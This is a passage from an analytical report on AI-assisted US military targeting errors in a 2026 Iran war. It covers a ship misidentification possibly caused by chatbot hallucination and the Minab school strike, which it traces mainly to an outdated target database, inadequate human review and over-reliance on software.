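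Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have since asked for inspectors general to investigate. Their letter, quoted in IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), refers to a "potential AI-hallucination", which is more cautious wording than CNN's source used. The senators also want to know whether there have been other significant, undisclosed failures. Without that information and the number of reports analysts wrote with chatbots, the ship incident gives neither a hallucination rate nor a share of errors caught. It might be the only serious error in 100,000 reports, or the only one of many that somebody noticed in time.

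### The school in Minab

The strike on a school in Minab is a different kind of case from the ship, although press accounts and the senators' letter often mention the two together. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds. Associated Press reporter Frankel (2026), in *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*, calls it the deadliest reported strike of the war.

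Counts of the dead still differ. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter article that draws on a Bloomberg investigation from September, reports at least 123 children killed and 150 to 175 deaths in total. Iran's state broadcaster, PressTV, gives 168 in *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026). O'Connor's figure of 156 falls within Erfan's range.

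The error began with an old US record that classified the building as an Iranian naval facility. The building later became a school. An intelligence analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, according to a Los Angeles Times report retold by The Decoder. The analyst's tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. People reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database, and the imagery was seven years old.

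Those repeated reviews show what happens to c when checkers lack independent information. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, explains that reviewers who did not compare current satellite pictures with older ones had little reason to doubt that the site was military. Five people who check a target against the same outdated record will all agree with it. Someone with an internet connection could have found the school in public sources, including Iranian business listings.

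Other safeguards existed, but it is unclear how far commanders used them. US doctrine includes target vetting, an optional step in which specialists check the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder reports that Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but that nobody outside knows whether it asked for vetting. In July, PressTV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026), apparently retelling a CNN report, alleged that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that intelligence on targets in Iran was out of date. If so, some of the checking worked, but people overrode it. An error that a system flags and a commander ignores has still survived checking, so an agency that measured c by counting its software's warnings would overestimate it.

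Accounts of AI's role have changed since the spring. In March, Albergotti's sources blamed the analysts who built the target lists over many years, and thought software would have been unlikely to make the same mistake. The Pentagon began an investigation that month and interviewed service members, but it delayed a separate intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In September, Erfan relates, Bloomberg cited officials involved in the unreleased inquiry who named flawed intelligence, outdated imagery, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI as contributing causes. PressTV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026) adds that officials knew within hours that the US was responsible.

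The two accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. People left a false entry in the database, and the force reduced its chances of finding the error by relying on software for work that used to take analysts hours. Erfan also mentions cuts to the office that works to protect civilians. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career and that by 2017 he could hardly find people for it. He saw no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. The inquiry's full findings may still change this explanation, since the public versions come from unnamed officials.

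Nothing in these accounts suggests that a language model invented the naval facility. A system that repeated the database entry would have made the same error as the model that calls a clinic a barracks because it is summarising an old file. A model that hallucinates half as often would not have saved the school. An automated check against public maps might have, and The Decoder reports that some targeting experts favour one. Such a check would catch errors by bringing in information that the database lacks, but it would also raise false alarms, and someone would need time to investigate them.

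The strike does not yield an error rate either, because dividing one known error by the 13,000 targets that US forces struck would assume that every other strike was correct. Investigators examined this strike because so many children died. A missile that hit an empty warehouse wrongly listed as an arms depot would have drawn no reporters, and the false entry might still be in the database.
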